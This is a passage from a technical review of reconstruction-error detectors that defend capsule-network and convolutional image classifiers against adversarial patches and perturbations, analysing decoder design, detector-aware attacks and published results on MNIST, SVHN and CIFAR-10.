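| Object with its whole surface altered | Yes | Usually | No | Only if the drawing looks wrong | Partly |

A harmless sticker may also raise the error. If a stop sign has a colourful band sticker on it and the network still classifies it correctly, the stop-sign capsule wins and the decoder draws a normal sign. If the decoder can't draw the sticker, the error inside it is about as large as for an adversarial patch with an equally busy pattern, so a sticker the same size as the patch may set off a false alarm.

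Qin and colleagues' results on corrupted digits are consistent with this. The capsule network misclassified 16.9% of digits with a zigzag drawn over them and 4.3% of digits with a dotted line, and the detector flagged essentially all of these errors. The marks themselves probably account for part of the reconstruction error. If so, the detector probably also flagged some digits that the network classified correctly.

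When a hand covers part of a sign but leaves enough of it visible, the network still gives the right label and the decoder draws the whole sign, including the part behind the hand. The reconstruction then differs from the image where the hand is, which may set off an alarm. If the hand hides so much that the wrong capsule wins and the network outputs "speed limit", an alarm is useful even without an attacker, because the label is wrong.

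A hand is fairly uniform in colour, so the error it causes depends on how different it looks from what the decoder reconstructs in its place. A pale hand might add little error over the sign's white lettering but a lot over the red part.

"Toaster" and "banana" are both correct labels for a photograph of a real toaster beside a banana. The capsules for both classes may be long, but the mask keeps only the longest. If that is the toaster's capsule, the decoder may leave the banana out of the reconstruction, and the detector may flag an ordinary photograph as adversarial.

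Sabour and colleagues' work with overlapping digits shows that a capsule can represent one object without including another that overlaps it. When they decoded the two longest capsules one at a time, each produced its own digit, even where the two digits shared pixels. But they had trained that decoder to draw one digit at a time. A detector's decoder learns to reconstruct the whole photograph, so it might include some of the surroundings.

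Decoding both capsules and combining the pictures would prevent the false alarm in the kitchen scene, but it would also help the attacker. If a toaster sticker lies beside a banana and the banana's capsule is still long, the combined picture would contain the banana again. The detector would lose the error from the missing banana and have to rely on the decoder's failure to draw the sticker. Combining the pictures would also fail with two toasters, because the 2017 design can't represent two instances of the same class in one image.

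The 3D-printed turtle that a classifier labelled as a rifle has its whole surface altered, so there is no separate patch for the decoder to fail on. Its colours are close to those of a normal turtle, so the alteration adds little error. Suppose the turtle fills 30% of an image with the simple background, and the altered pattern raises the error on the turtle from 0.01 to 0.02. With the invented figures for that background, the error over the whole image is 0.013, well below the threshold of 0.02.

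Detection then depends on the decoder drawing a rifle where the turtle is. If this raises the error on the turtle to 0.1, the turtle contributes 0.03 and the rest of the image 0.007, for a total of 0.037, and the detector flags the image. But if the pose of the rifle capsule still encodes a rounded brown shape on a pale background, the decoder may draw something close enough to the turtle to avoid detection. Making one object work from many viewpoints is also easier for the attacker than making a patch work in any scene.

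Adding an object gives the detector different evidence from altering the target. When an attacker puts a toaster sticker beside a banana, the banana itself is unchanged, and the error can rise because the banana is missing from the reconstruction. The sticker may raise the error further. An attacker who controls the target's surface can remove much of this evidence by shifting the surface's colours towards whatever the decoder draws for the wrong class.

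With this detector in place, altering the target may be a greater threat than adding objects. It takes more access, but it lets the attacker control the pixels that would otherwise expose the wrong label. Deng and colleagues' view that added objects are the greater threat applies to an undefended system.

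## Design choices in the classifier and decoder

The reconstruction error a patch adds depends partly on the network's design. The designer has to decide what the decoder receives, where the network records the background, how to measure the difference between the input and its reconstruction, and whether to use capsules. Most of the evidence on these choices comes from tests with small perturbations, and it applies to patches only if they affect a network in much the same way.

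### What the decoder receives

Qin and colleagues compared three ways of feeding the decoder on CIFAR-10, using detector-aware PGD that could change each pixel by up to 8/255. The first network masked every class capsule except the winner. The second passed all the class capsules to the decoder. The third, based on a deeper capsule network called DeepCaps, passed the winning capsule's values to the decoder as a single short vector. At equal false-positive rates, the masked network missed the fewest attacks, the single-vector network missed slightly more, and the all-capsule network missed the most. The results are plotted as curves without numerical values, so the size of the gaps is hard to state.

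A simplified decoder shows why more information can make detection worse. Suppose the decoder multiplies each class capsule's numbers by a matrix and adds up the results. Let $S_c$ be the set of images it can draw from capsule $c$ alone, and $S$ the set it can draw from all the capsules together. Every image in $S_c$ is also in $S$, because the other capsules can be zero. For any input $x$ and any class $c$, therefore,

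$$\min_{y \in S} \|x-y\|_2 \;\le\; \min_{y \in S_c} \|x-y\|_2$$

The lowest reconstruction error a decoder can reach depends on the predicted class if the decoder is masked to use only that class's capsule, but not if it uses all ten capsules. For a clean 9, the capsule for 9 already allows a good reconstruction, so adding the other nine lowers the error only a little. For a 9 that an attacker has made the network classify as a 1, adding the other nine can remove most of the error. Detection relies on a gap in error between clean and attacked images, and the extra capsules shrink it. They also give an attacker who knows about the detector more values to adjust.

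A different weakness of the single vector is that an attacker might make the wrong capsule win while its numbers still reconstruct the true object. In a masked decoder's input, the position of the nonzero numbers identifies the winning class. A decoder that always receives one short vector uses the same weights for every class, so only the values of those numbers can indicate the class. Qin and colleagues write that the single-vector design feeds the class information to the decoder more explicitly, but their figure caption calls the same information "class-independent". The caption fits the result better, though the gap was small and other differences between the networks might also explain it.

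### A separate place for the background

A decoder given only sixteen numbers may be unable to reconstruct a photograph's detailed background. Clean images then have large reconstruction errors, and the detection threshold has to be high. In *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks*, Qin and colleagues added background capsules, which belong to no class and which the mask never removes. The final layer has 25 capsules, ten for the classes and fifteen for the background. The decoder reconstructs the image from the winning class capsule and all fifteen background capsules.

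Background capsules could make smaller patches detectable. In the invented example used earlier, a patch with a mean squared error of 0.1 had to cover 25% of an image with a busy background to trigger an alarm. If background capsules halved both the usual error and the threshold, the patch would need to cover only 11%.

Nothing in the training forces the background capsules to describe only the background. Each capsule holds 4 numbers on SVHN and 8 on CIFAR-10, so the decoder gets 4 numbers from the winning class and 60 from the background capsules on SVHN, and 8 and 120 on CIFAR-10. That is enough for the background capsules to describe the object too, and then the reconstruction can match the input even when the predicted class is wrong. They might also describe a patch, which would remove the reconstruction error the detector relies on.

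Qin and colleagues' description of attacked images suggests that some of this happens. The reconstruction often looked closer to the clean image than to the attacker's target class, or was blurry. In one example, an attack made the network label a 4 as a 3, but when they fed the reconstruction back into the network, it output "4".

Deng and colleagues suggest separating the object from the background more directly, either with an architecture that learns to segment images by itself or by training on images in which people have outlined the objects. They leave both ideas for future work.

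### Two more ways to raise an alarm

Qin and colleagues based a new test on the 4 that was reconstructed as a "4". Their network flags an input if any of three detectors flags it. The global threshold detector uses the original rule, $d(x) > \theta$.

The local best detector draws the image from every class capsule in turn and raises an alarm if the winning capsule's drawing isn't the closest to the input:

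$$\arg\min_j \|r(v_j) - x\|_2 \neq f(x)$$

The cycle-consistency detector classifies the reconstruction and raises an alarm if its label differs from the input's:

$$f\big(r(v_{f(x)})\big) \neq f(x)$$

The global threshold detector and the cycle-consistency detector catch opposite failures. Suppose an attacker has made the network label a 4 as a 3. If the decoder produces a 3, the reconstruction is far from the input and the global threshold detector can catch it. If the decoder produces a 4, the error may be small, but the network will probably label the reconstruction "4" and the cycle-consistency detector will flag it. To escape both, the attacker needs a reconstruction that is close to the input and that the network still labels "3".

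The third detector works only if the network can read its own drawings. When Qin and colleagues trained a network without preparing it for this, the detector flagged 33.46% of clean CIFAR-10 images. They therefore added a cycle-consistency loss to the training,

$$\ell_{cyc} = \ell_{net}\big(f(r(v_{f(x)})),\, f(x)\big)$$

where $\ell_{net}$ is cross-entropy, a standard classification loss. It is large when the network assigns a low probability to the original label after seeing the reconstruction. They multiplied it by 0.0005 before adding it to the margin and reconstruction losses. The loss rewards drawings that the network labels consistently, which need not be drawings that look right to a person.

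Raising $\theta$ makes the global threshold detector flag fewer inputs, but the two new detectors have no threshold and keep raising the same false alarms. The combined false-positive rate therefore cannot fall below the rate those two produce together. This could rule out the combination for a car or a busy website, which would need a low rate.

Qin and colleagues tested this design only on perturbations, but the local best detector could suit patches. The squared error for class $j$ is the sum of the error inside the patch, $P_j$, and the error elsewhere, $E_j$. If no capsule can reconstruct the patch, $P_j$ is about the same for every class, and the class with the smallest $E_j$ has the smallest total. If a patch on a stop sign changes the predicted label but the stop-sign capsule still reconstructs the sign best, the detector raises an alarm however small the patch is. For the same reason,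 a harmless sticker that leaves the label correct shouldn't trigger it.

Choosing the class whose reconstruction is closest to the input works only if the true class's capsule still produces a good reconstruction. In the examples that Frosst and colleagues published, no capsule did so after an attack. The shared background capsules also make the ten reconstructions more alike, so small accidental differences could determine which is closest.

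### Tests of the combined detector

The network classified 96.5% of clean images correctly on SVHN and 92.6% on CIFAR-10. Qin and colleagues attacked it with PGD, the Carlini-Wagner attack and EAD, an attack that limits the sum of the absolute pixel changes. They also designed a detector-aware version of PGD, which alternates between a step that pushes the network towards the target label and a step that lowers

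$$\alpha_1\|r(v_{f(x')})-x'\|_2 \;-\; \alpha_2\,\frac{\sum_{k\neq f(x')}\|r(v_k)-x'\|_2}{n-1} \;+\; \alpha_3\,\ell_{net}\big(f(r(v_{f(x')})), f(x')\big)$$

where $x'$ is the attacked image and $n$ is the number of classes. Each term is aimed at one detector. The first brings the winning reconstruction closer to the input, the second pushes the others away, and the third makes the network give the reconstruction the same label as the attacked image.

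The attack worked best with $\alpha_1=1$, $\alpha_2=0$ and $\alpha_3=20$, so the final version did not directly target the local best detector. Qin and colleagues think the first two terms conflict because all the reconstructions use the same background capsules. Moving the winning reconstruction closer to the input tends to move the others closer too.

The table shows how often each attack produced its target label, whether or not a detector flagged the image. Both versions of PGD could change each pixel by up to 16/255 on SVHN and 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

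| Attack | SVHN, white-box | SVHN, black-box | CIFAR-10, white-box | CIFAR-10, black-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAD | 100.0% | 10.1% | 100.0% | 6.9% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 97.6% | 1.7% | 78.0% | 1.6% |
| PGD | 96.0% | 28.7% | 49.3% | 15.5% |
| Detector-aware PGD | 69.0% | 37.0% | 46.8% | 12.9% |

On CIFAR-10, at a 5% false-positive rate, the undetected success rate was 4.6% for the white-box Carlini-Wagner attack and 28.9% for detector-aware PGD. Detector-aware attacks on two other recent detectors had undetected success rates of 97.8% and 98.4%.

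Much of that difference comes from the classifier. Attacks on the other two systems fooled the classifier nearly every time, while detector-aware PGD fooled the capsule network only 46.8% of the time. Even without a detector, the capsule network's undetected rate would therefore have been less than half of the others'. Its three detectors together missed 62% of the successful PGD attacks (28.9/46.8). Against the Carlini-Wagner attack, which was not designed to evade the detectors, they missed only 6%.

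In the black-box tests, the highest undetected success rate was about 13%, on CIFAR-10. No black-box attack fooled the classifier on more than 15.5% of CIFAR-10 images, so in that case the detectors must have missed at least five-sixths of the successful attacks. The rate was low mostly because attacks failed to transfer from the substitute network, which had the same architecture as the target.

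The three detectors combined outperformed each detector alone against every attack tested. The cycle-consistency detector was the best single detector against ordinary PGD at a low false-positive rate. The full design also did better on CIFAR-10 than a network trained without the cycle-consistency loss and protected by the other two detectors. That comparison changes both the training and the number of detectors, so it doesn't show how much each change contributed.

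### Attacks that draw the target class

To evade the combined detector, an attacker needs an input whose reconstruction closely matches it and is recognisable as the target class. The easiest way to create one may be to make the image itself look like the target class. Qin and colleagues call such an attack "deflected", because a person would then give the image the same label as the network.

Five people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, labelled each of 1,500 SVHN images without being told what the study was about. The images included clean ones, undetected attacks on the capsule network, and successful attacks on a convolutional network that differed only in having a convolutional layer in place of the capsule layer. People chose the attacker's label for 69.7% of the undetected black-box attacks on the capsule network, compared with 14.3%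 of the successful black-box attacks on the convolutional network.

This is better evidence than the researchers' own impressions in the earlier papers, and the difference between the networks is large. The 69.7% is harder to interpret. The method description suggests that it is a share of the images on which all five people agreed, excluding the ambiguous ones, but the paper's conclusion presents it as a share of all undetected black-box attacks. If the first reading is right, fewer than 69.7% of the undetected attacks clearly looked like the target.

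The figure also covers only black-box attacks. White-box attacks succeeded far more often, but people chose the target label less often for them. On CIFAR-10, the altered images did not reliably resemble the target class, though people would find them harder to identify than clean ones. The paper's convincing CIFAR-10 examples were hand-picked, one for each class, from attacks that could change each pixel by up to 25/255, about three times the limit in the main tests.

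Deflecting a patch would achieve much less than deflecting a perturbation. An attacker with a large enough patch could print the target on it, for example by covering a stop sign with a picture of a speed-limit sign. The network would correctly identify the speed-limit sign in the image, but the car would still fail to stop.

### Clean accuracy

Deng and colleagues could not get satisfactory accuracy on SVHN and CIFAR-10 with the original EM-routing network. They saw this as a security problem because an image the network already misclassifies is "adversarial from the start", with no effort from the attacker.

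Low accuracy also harms the detector through its threshold. When the network misclassifies a clean image, the decoder reconstructs it from the wrong capsule, just as it does after a successful attack. The threshold flags only 50 of every 1,000 clean images, so if the network misclassifies 320 of the 1,000, the detector must accept at least 270 reconstructions from the wrong capsule.

| Network and dataset | Clean accuracy | Misclassified per 1,000 | Share of these that must pass |
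|---|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues, original capsule network, CIFAR-10 | 68.0% | 320 | At least 84% |
| Deng and colleagues, improved capsule network, CIFAR-10 | 76.2% | 238 | At least 79% |
| Qin and colleagues, network with background capsules, CIFAR-10 | 92.6% | 74 | At least 32% |
| Deng and colleagues, original capsule network, MNIST | 99.3% | 7 | 0% |

These limits apply to the network's natural mistakes, however good the decoder is. But a patch can add reconstruction error of its own, so the detector might still catch patches that it would miss if the wrong capsule were the only source of error. Setting the threshold from correctly classified images would avoid the problem, but the detector would then flag more than 5% of clean images overall.

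Deng and colleagues made two changes to raise accuracy and tested each on smallNORB, a dataset of photographs of toys. The first is matrix-capsule dropout. Ordinary dropout switches off random units during training so that the network can't rely too heavily on any one unit. Matrix-capsule dropout has a 50% chance of setting a capsule's probability of presence to zero, and it leaves the capsule's pose matrix unchanged. They applied it to the two layers before the class capsules, after the last routing step.

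Dropout, which switches off random whole capsules during training, raised average test accuracy from 94.33% to 95.55% in a comparison of four networks with dropout and four without, each trained for 120 hours. The worst network with dropout was more accurate than the best one without. Both kinds classified more than 99.9% of the training images correctly, so dropout mainly reduced overfitting. Switching off random connections between capsules instead gave 94.10%, slightly worse than using no dropout.

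These accuracies were measured at the point in training when each network did best on the test images, so they are somewhat optimistic. The baseline was also weak, with an error rate of 5.7%. Hinton and colleagues had reached 1.4% on the same dataset with the architecture that Deng and colleagues built on. A better-trained network might gain less from dropout.

The other change, affine voting, adds a learned matrix to each vote:

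$$V_{ij} = M_i W_{ij} + B_{ij}$$

The only new term in affine voting is the bias $B_{ij}$, which doubles the trainable parameters in the capsule layers but adds only about 2% to the time for each pass through the training data. In ten training runs with the bias and ten without, the networks with it reached good accuracy sooner and ended up more accurate. A statistical test on the differences in accuracy between the two groups over passes 70 to 100 gave p = 0.010. If the test treated successive passes as separate observations, this p-value is too low, because a network's accuracy changes little from one pass to the next.

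The bias has a theoretical cost that Deng and colleagues don't discuss. In the original network, votes that agree continue to agree when the viewpoint changes. With a bias, if a change of viewpoint multiplies every pose by $R$, the new vote is

$$R M_i W_{ij} + B_{ij} = R V_{ij} + (I-R)B_{ij}$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The last term differs from part to part, so it can break the agreement. Take poses that consist of a single number for size. A nose votes 3 + 1 = 4 for the size of the face, and a mouth votes 1 + 3 = 4. If the face comes closer and both parts double in size, the votes become 6 + 1 = 7 and 2 + 3 = 5. Without the biases, two matching votes of 4 would both have become 8. The results on smallNORB suggest that the gain in flexibility outweighs this loss, at least there.

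With both changes, accuracy rose from 90.9% to 94.8% on SVHN and from 68.0% to 76.2% on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 result is still far below the 92% that Qin and colleagues' networks reached. One reason may be that Deng and colleagues stopped training their capsule networks after five days, whether or not the networks had finished learning. Higher accuracy did not always bring better detection in the patch experiments.

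### Measuring the difference between two images

The distance between an image and its reconstruction is used both to train the decoder and to decide whether to raise an alarm. All these studies use Euclidean distance, which compares each pixel only with the pixel in the same place and can therefore give odd results.

Take a 4×4 image with a white vertical stroke in the second column. One decoder draws the same stroke in the third column. The drawing is wrong by 1 at eight pixels, so its error is √8, or about 2.8. Another decoder draws no stroke at all, only a uniform dark grey of 0.25. Its error is

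$$\sqrt{4 \times 0.75^2 + 12 \times 0.25^2} = \sqrt{3} \approx 1.7$$

By this measure, the featureless grey is the better copy. A decoder trained on such a distance tends to blur whatever it can't place exactly, which is probably one reason its reconstructions are so smooth.

The distance can also be smaller for a patch that a person would notice at once than for a difference in brightness that they might not notice. On a 32×32 colour image, a reconstruction that is too bright by 0.1 everywhere has an error of 5.5. A patch that covers 5% of the image, with a mean squared error of 0.1 inside it, contributes only 3.9.

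Qin and colleagues warn that Euclidean distance may work even less well on collections such as ImageNet, where two photographs can show the same thing and have very different pixels. They suggest looking for a better measure of similarity and cite two papers, one of which proposes comparing images by their deep features. In general, such a measure passes both images through a trained network and compares the responses of its inner layers:

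$$d_\phi(x) = \|\phi(r(v_{f(x)})) - \phi(x)\|_2$$

where $\phi(x)$ stands for those responses. A stroke shifted by one pixel changes them much less than a missing stroke does. Qin and colleagues did not test this.

The drawback of a feature-based distance is that $\phi$ is itself a neural network, which an attacker can fool. Schott and colleagues dropped their encoder at the classification stage for the same reason. A patch works by producing strong responses in a network's inner layers, so a feature-based distance might detect it more easily than a pixel distance. But an attacker who knows about the detector could design the patch so that the input and its reconstruction produce similar responses in $\phi$ even though they look different.

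The two detectors from *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks* can be seen as partial substitutes for a better distance metric. The local best detector still measures pixel error, but it only compares the errors of different reconstructions of the same image, so a background that is hard to reconstruct matters less. The cycle-consistency detector runs the classifier on the reconstruction to check whether it gets the same class as the input.

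### Whether the detector needs capsules

In Qin and colleagues' tests, capsule networks let fewer detector-aware perturbations through than convolutional networks with the same decoder. But the two architectures differ in several ways, and the comparison doesn't show which difference helped.

In *Capsule Network is Not More Robust than Convolutional Network*, Gu and colleagues changed one component of the 2017 capsule network at a time and measured accuracy on distorted single digits and on pairs of overlapping digits. The table gives the accuracy without and with each component, in that order. The two columns start from different networks, so only the changes within a cell are comparable.

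| Component | Distorted digits | Overlapping digits |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamic routing | 93.6 → 90.1 | 90.1 → 93.3 |
| A separate matrix for each lower capsule, instead of a shared one | 93.6 → 80.5 | 86.4 → 93.3 |
| Squashing function | 80.4 → 93.6 | 87.2 → 93.3 |
| Margin loss, instead of cross-entropy | 94.7 → 93.6 | 91.2 → 93.3 |
| Masked decoder, instead of none | 93.5 → 93.6 | 90.2 → 93.3 |

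Routing and the separate matrices that produce the votes made the network worse at recognising distorted digits but better at recognising overlapping ones. Gu and colleagues attribute the improvement to the extra modelling capacity rather than to anything special about capsules. A convolutional network with large filters reached 97.1% on overlapping digits, compared with 95.2% for the capsule network. The results on overlapping digits are relevant to patches because a patch covers part of an object and competes with it for the label.

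The researchers also measured how well a capsule represents different properties of a digit with separate numbers. They shifted, rotated or stretched a digit and scored how far the response was concentrated in a few numbers. For vertical shifts, the score was 0.0009 for a convolutional network with an unmasked decoder and 0.0032 with a masked one. Adding the squashing function raised it to 0.3192, and adding routing to that network lowered it to 0.0464. The mask and the squashing function therefore account for the separation, and a designer can use both without routing. The paper leaves open whether this separation makes attacks easier to detect.

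Gu and colleagues deliberately left adversarial attacks aside because defences so often fail against newer attacks. Marchisio, De Marco and colleagues (2023), in *RobCaps*, did test them. They compared DeepCaps with ResNet20, a widely used convolutional network, and with a plain convolutional network of the same depth as DeepCaps. One of their datasets consists of German traffic signs, which is closer to the stop-sign example than anything in the detection studies. The table shows the accuracy that remained after a PGD attack:

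| Dataset and limit per pixel | DeepCaps | ResNet20 |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.05 | 1.2% | 86.8% |
| Traffic signs, 0.02 | 50.4% | 19.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.005 | 37.5% | 1.4% |

DeepCaps did far better on traffic signs and CIFAR-10 but far worse on handwritten digits. It also resisted PGD better than the plain convolutional network on traffic signs and CIFAR-10. Marchisio and colleagues conclude that capsules help on more complex images. However, the perturbation limits are very small, and the CIFAR-10 limit is less than a sixth of the 8/255 that Qin and colleagues allowed.

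Removing dynamic routing from DeepCaps reduced the Carlini-Wagner attack's success rate from 86.8% to 74.0% on digits and from 98.8% to 84.1% on traffic signs. The attack also needed larger changes to the images. Accuracy on shifted, rotated and zoomed images rose slightly on all three datasets. The attack ran for at most ten steps on MNIST and five on CIFAR-10, while Qin and colleagues had used 1,000, so an attack with more steps might have removed some of the differences.

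The two studies reach opposite conclusions about capsule networks as a whole, partly because they measure different things, but both find that dynamic routing adds little. Gu (2022), in *Explainability and Robustness of Deep Visual Classification Models*, describes a capsule network that replaces routing with another way of combining the capsules, and reports better accuracy and resistance to attacks.

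Routing may make a capsule network look more robust than it is. In their paper on the vote attack, Gu and colleagues suggest that routing obscures the gradients that attackers use. On CIFAR-10, an ordinary PGD attack reduced a capsule network's accuracy to 17.3% and a comparable convolutional network's to 0%. Attacking the votes directly, which bypasses routing, reduced the capsule network's accuracy to 4.8%. Some of the advantage that Qin and colleagues found for capsule networks may therefore come from attacks that were poorly suited to capsule networks.

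The network in *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks* makes only one routing pass, so each lower capsule divides its output equally among the higher capsules, and there is no routing by agreement. The network still has a separate group of numbers for each class, a squashing function and a mask, which makes it similar to the masked convolutional network with squashing that Gu and colleagues built.

Neither the component study nor *RobCaps* tested the reconstruction detector or adversarial patches. Gu's thesis includes patch attacks, but on vision transformers and convolutional networks. Qin and colleagues did not compare their original capsule network with a masked network that used squashing but no routing, so their results can't separate the effect of routing from that of the simpler parts.

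## The patch experiments on MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10

Deng and colleagues attacked three networks on three datasets with simulated patches. For each network and dataset, they made one naive patch and fourteen detector-aware ones, which differed in how heavily the attack weighted low reconstruction error. They pasted each of the 135 patches onto thousands of test images. On MNIST's handwritten digits, the capsule detectors caught nearly all the naive patches and most of the detector-aware ones. On CIFAR-10's photographs, about four in five of the detector-aware patches that fooled a classifier also got past its detector.

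### The three networks

The plain network is AlexNet with a new second-to-last layer, which holds ten groups of sixteen numbers, one for each class. A linear layer turns each group into a score for its class. AlexNet takes images 224 pixels wide, so Deng and colleagues enlarged every image to that size, and this network's decoder had to reconstruct the enlarged image.

The other two are the EM-routing capsule network and an improved version of it with capsule dropout and affine voting. Each has an ordinary convolutional layer followed by four capsule layers. The capsule networks use the images at their original size.

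All three networks pass the decoder only the sixteen numbers of the predicted class, as a single vector. Qin and colleagues found this design slightly worse than passing a masked list of all the class capsules.

The capsule networks were also less accurate than they could have been. The original one misclassified 32% of clean CIFAR-10 images, while Hinton and colleagues had reported 11.9% for a version with 256 channels in the first layer, twice as many as Deng and colleagues used. Stopping the training after five days may have contributed, and so may the difficulty of reproducing EM routing. An open-source reimplementation of Hinton and colleagues' network lists several attempts, the best of which reached 95.4% accuracy on smallNORB, compared with the 97.8% it gives for their own version. An undertrained network probably has an undertrained decoder too, which raises the reconstruction errors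 on clean images and therefore the detection threshold.

### The attack

Every patch was meant to make the network output class 0, an arbitrary choice. That is the digit 0 in MNIST and SVHN, and aeroplanes in the usual numbering of CIFAR-10. The naive attack minimises the average, over images and placements, of

$$J(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i\neq 0} Z_i(x') - Z_0(x'),\; -\kappa\Big)$$

where $x'$ is the image with the patch and $Z_i$ is the network's score for class $i$. The cost falls as class 0 pulls ahead of its nearest rival and stops falling once the lead reaches $\kappa$, which Deng and colleagues set to 20. (Their printed formula has an extra plus sign that, taken literally, would leave $\kappa$ with no effect.)

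The detector-aware attack adds the reconstruction error, with weight $\lambda$:

$$J(x') + \lambda\,\frac{\|r(x') - x'\|_2}{h\,w}$$

Here $r(x')$ is the reconstruction, and $h$ and $w$ are the image's height and width. The attack uses the reconstruction error because the alarm's yes-or-no output gives the optimisation no useful gradient. This substitute is workable but slightly wasteful, because the attack keeps lowering the error on images already below the threshold, where the attacker gains nothing. An attack that penalised only the excess over the threshold could focus more on fooling the classifier.

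Deng and colleagues tried fourteen positive values of $\lambda$: 0.5 to 5 in steps of 0.5, then 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000. They call the attack with the highest undetected success rate across these values the best detector-aware attack. They excluded images whose true class is 0 from the results, leaving about 9,000 test images each for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and about 24,000 for SVHN.

### How large the patches were

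The patches varied in size during optimisation but were all the same size in the tests. Deng and colleagues' table captions give that size as 40% of the image's area, which is hard to reconcile with the code they used to place the patches.

Brown, Mané and colleagues, in *Code from Adversarial Patch*, cut the patch to a circle and measure its scale as the circle's width divided by the image's width. A circle of scale $s$ covers $\pi s^2/4$ of the image. Deng and colleagues optimised their patches at scales between 10% and 50%, so these covered 0.8% to 20% of the image. A patch would need a scale of 71%, outside that range, to cover 40% of the image.

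If 40% is the area, every test patch was larger than any used to optimise the attack, and a patch optimised at the tested size might have worked better. If 40% is the scale, the patches covered only about 13% of the image, and the detection results would be more impressive because a smaller patch adds less error. In the earlier invented example, the patch with an error of 0.1 would trigger an alarm at 13% coverage against the simple background but not against the busy one. The captions suggest that 40% is the area, but the numbers are not enough to confirm this.

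### Results for the naive and strongest patches

Each cell of this table lists the figure for the naive patch, then the figure for the strongest detector-aware patch. All figures except $\lambda$ are percentages. ADR is the detection rate, AFR is the fooling rate, and ASR is the undetected success rate. The miss rate is ASR divided by AFR.

| Dataset and network | Clean accuracy | Strongest λ | ADR | AFR | ASR | Miss rate |
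|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, plain | 99.5 | 10,000 | 18.0 → 7.8 | 0.26 → 0.26 | 0.09 → 0.22 | 35 → 87 |
| MNIST, original capsule | 99.3 | 1 | 98.6 → 87.0 | 5.2 → 2.5 | 0.26 → 0.56 | 5 → 22 |
| MNIST, improved capsule | 99.5 | 1 | 98.8 → 81.3 | 2.6 → 1.7 | 0.12 → 0.60 | 5 → 35 |
| SVHN, plain | 92.4 | 0.5 | 24.9 → 30.2 | 2.6 → 3.5 | 1.9 → 2.6 | 74 → 75 |
| SVHN, original capsule | 90.9 | 2.5 | 83.5 → 17.5 | 14.7 → 12.2 | 2.3 → 10.6 | 16 → 87 |
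| SVHN, improved capsule | 94.8 | 5 | 60.7 → 33.1 | 16.2 → 14.2 | 6.5 → 9.8 | 40 → 69 |
| CIFAR-10, plain | 80.8 | 100 | 30.9 → 24.4 | 30.7 → 44.9 | 23.5 → 35.6 | 76 → 79 |
| CIFAR-10, original capsule | 68.0 | 10 | 55.4 → 18.8 | 56.5 → 56.8 | 27.1 → 47.2 | 48 → 83 |
| CIFAR-10, improved capsule | 76.2 | 5 | 40.4 → 25.3 | 38.0 → 36.5 | 24.8 → 29.4 | 65 → 81 |

On MNIST, the capsule detectors flagged nearly 99% of the images with a naive patch and over 80% of those with the strongest detector-aware patch. But few patches fooled any of the networks, so the miss rates are based on few successful attacks. The original capsule network's detector missed 23 of about 470 successful naive attacks and 50 of about 227 successful detector-aware ones, which is enough to show that its miss rate rose. The plain network's detector missed 8 of 23 successful naive attacks and 20 of 23 successful detector-aware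 ones. Deng and colleagues attribute the attacks' low success to the low resolution of the images.

Detection fell most sharply on SVHN, where the original capsule network's detector missed 16% of the successful patches when the attacker ignored it and 87% when the attacker took it into account. The improved network's detector did worse when the attacker ignored it but better when the attacker took it into account, missing 69% of the successful patches in that case.

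On CIFAR-10, the detectors for all three networks caught only 17% to 21% of the successful attacks that used the strongest detector-aware patches. The improved capsule network had the lowest undetected success rate, 29.4%, compared with 47.2% for the original. Nearly all of that advantage came from its classifier being harder to fool, since its detector still missed 81% of the successful patches, compared with 83% for the original.

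The fall from MNIST to CIFAR-10 fits other researchers' findings on the decoders. *Pushing the Limits of Capsule Networks* (2021) also trained capsule networks on these three datasets and on Fashion-MNIST, and its best reconstructions were of MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. The fourth premise of the argument for detecting patches implies that a patch has to add more error to stand out where the decoder already reconstructs clean images poorly.

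### What the fooling rate counts

Judging from the numbers that Deng and colleagues report, the fooling rate seems to include only images that the network labels as class 0, although one would expect it to include every mislabeled image.

The clearest case is the improved capsule network on CIFAR-10. It misclassified 23.8% of clean images, but its fooling rate was 1.7% with the patch made at $\lambda$ = 10,000. If the rate counted every wrong label, covering part of each photograph would have corrected most of the network's mistakes. The plain network on MNIST also had a lower fooling rate (0.26%) than clean error rate (0.5%).

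This is an inference, but it is hard to see how else the figures could arise. It means the undetected success rates measure how often an attacker gets the chosen label, and they leave out undetected patches that cause some other wrong label. A patch that hides half of a 7 may well turn it into a 1. For a car at a stop sign, any wrong label is a failure, so the table probably understates how often the whole system fails.

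The inference also weakens an explanation that Deng and colleagues give for the improved capsule network's lower undetected success rates on CIFAR-10. They attribute the large differences to its higher clean accuracy, since it misclassifies fewer images without an attack. If errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong labels, the original network's 32% error rate would put about 3.6% of unattacked images in class 0, and the improved network's 23.8% would put about 2.6% there. The difference is about one percentage point, while the undetected success rates of the strongest patches differ by almost 18 points.

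### Patches that the decoder can redraw

At $\lambda$ = 10,000 the label has almost no influence on the attack, so these patches show how well a decoder can reconstruct a patch designed to be easy to reconstruct. The table gives the detection rate and then the fooling rate, both in per cent.

| Network | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 7.8 / 0.3 | 7.9 / 1.5 | 4.9 / 2.2 |
| Original capsule | 42.4 / 0.7 | 6.7 / 2.2 | 4.1 / 4.8 |
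| Improved capsule | 36.0 / 0.4 | 5.6 / 0.4 | 3.9 / 1.7 |

On CIFAR-10, the detectors flagged 4% to 5% of the patched images, no more than the 5% of clean images that they flag by design. All three decoders could therefore reconstruct a photograph with a large patch about as well as a clean one. For the capsule networks, the rate was slightly below 5%, which suggests that the patch was sometimes easier to reconstruct than the part of the photograph it covered.

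This is direct evidence against the third premise, that the decoder cannot reconstruct the patch. The premise holds for many patches made without regard to the detector, but it fails once an attacker looks for a patch that the decoder can reconstruct. Leaving patches out of the training data does not prevent this, since none of the decoders was trained on patches.

On MNIST, by contrast, the original capsule network flagged 42% to 43% of patched digits from $\lambda$ = 5 upwards, and multiplying $\lambda$ by another two thousand made no difference. This is probably because the patch lands in a random place and often covers part of a digit. Even a plain black disc, which would be easy to redraw on a black background, cuts through the strokes and leaves a shape that the decoder never learned. A better optimiser might still lower the rate. The plain network flagged only 8% of the digits with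 its own patch.

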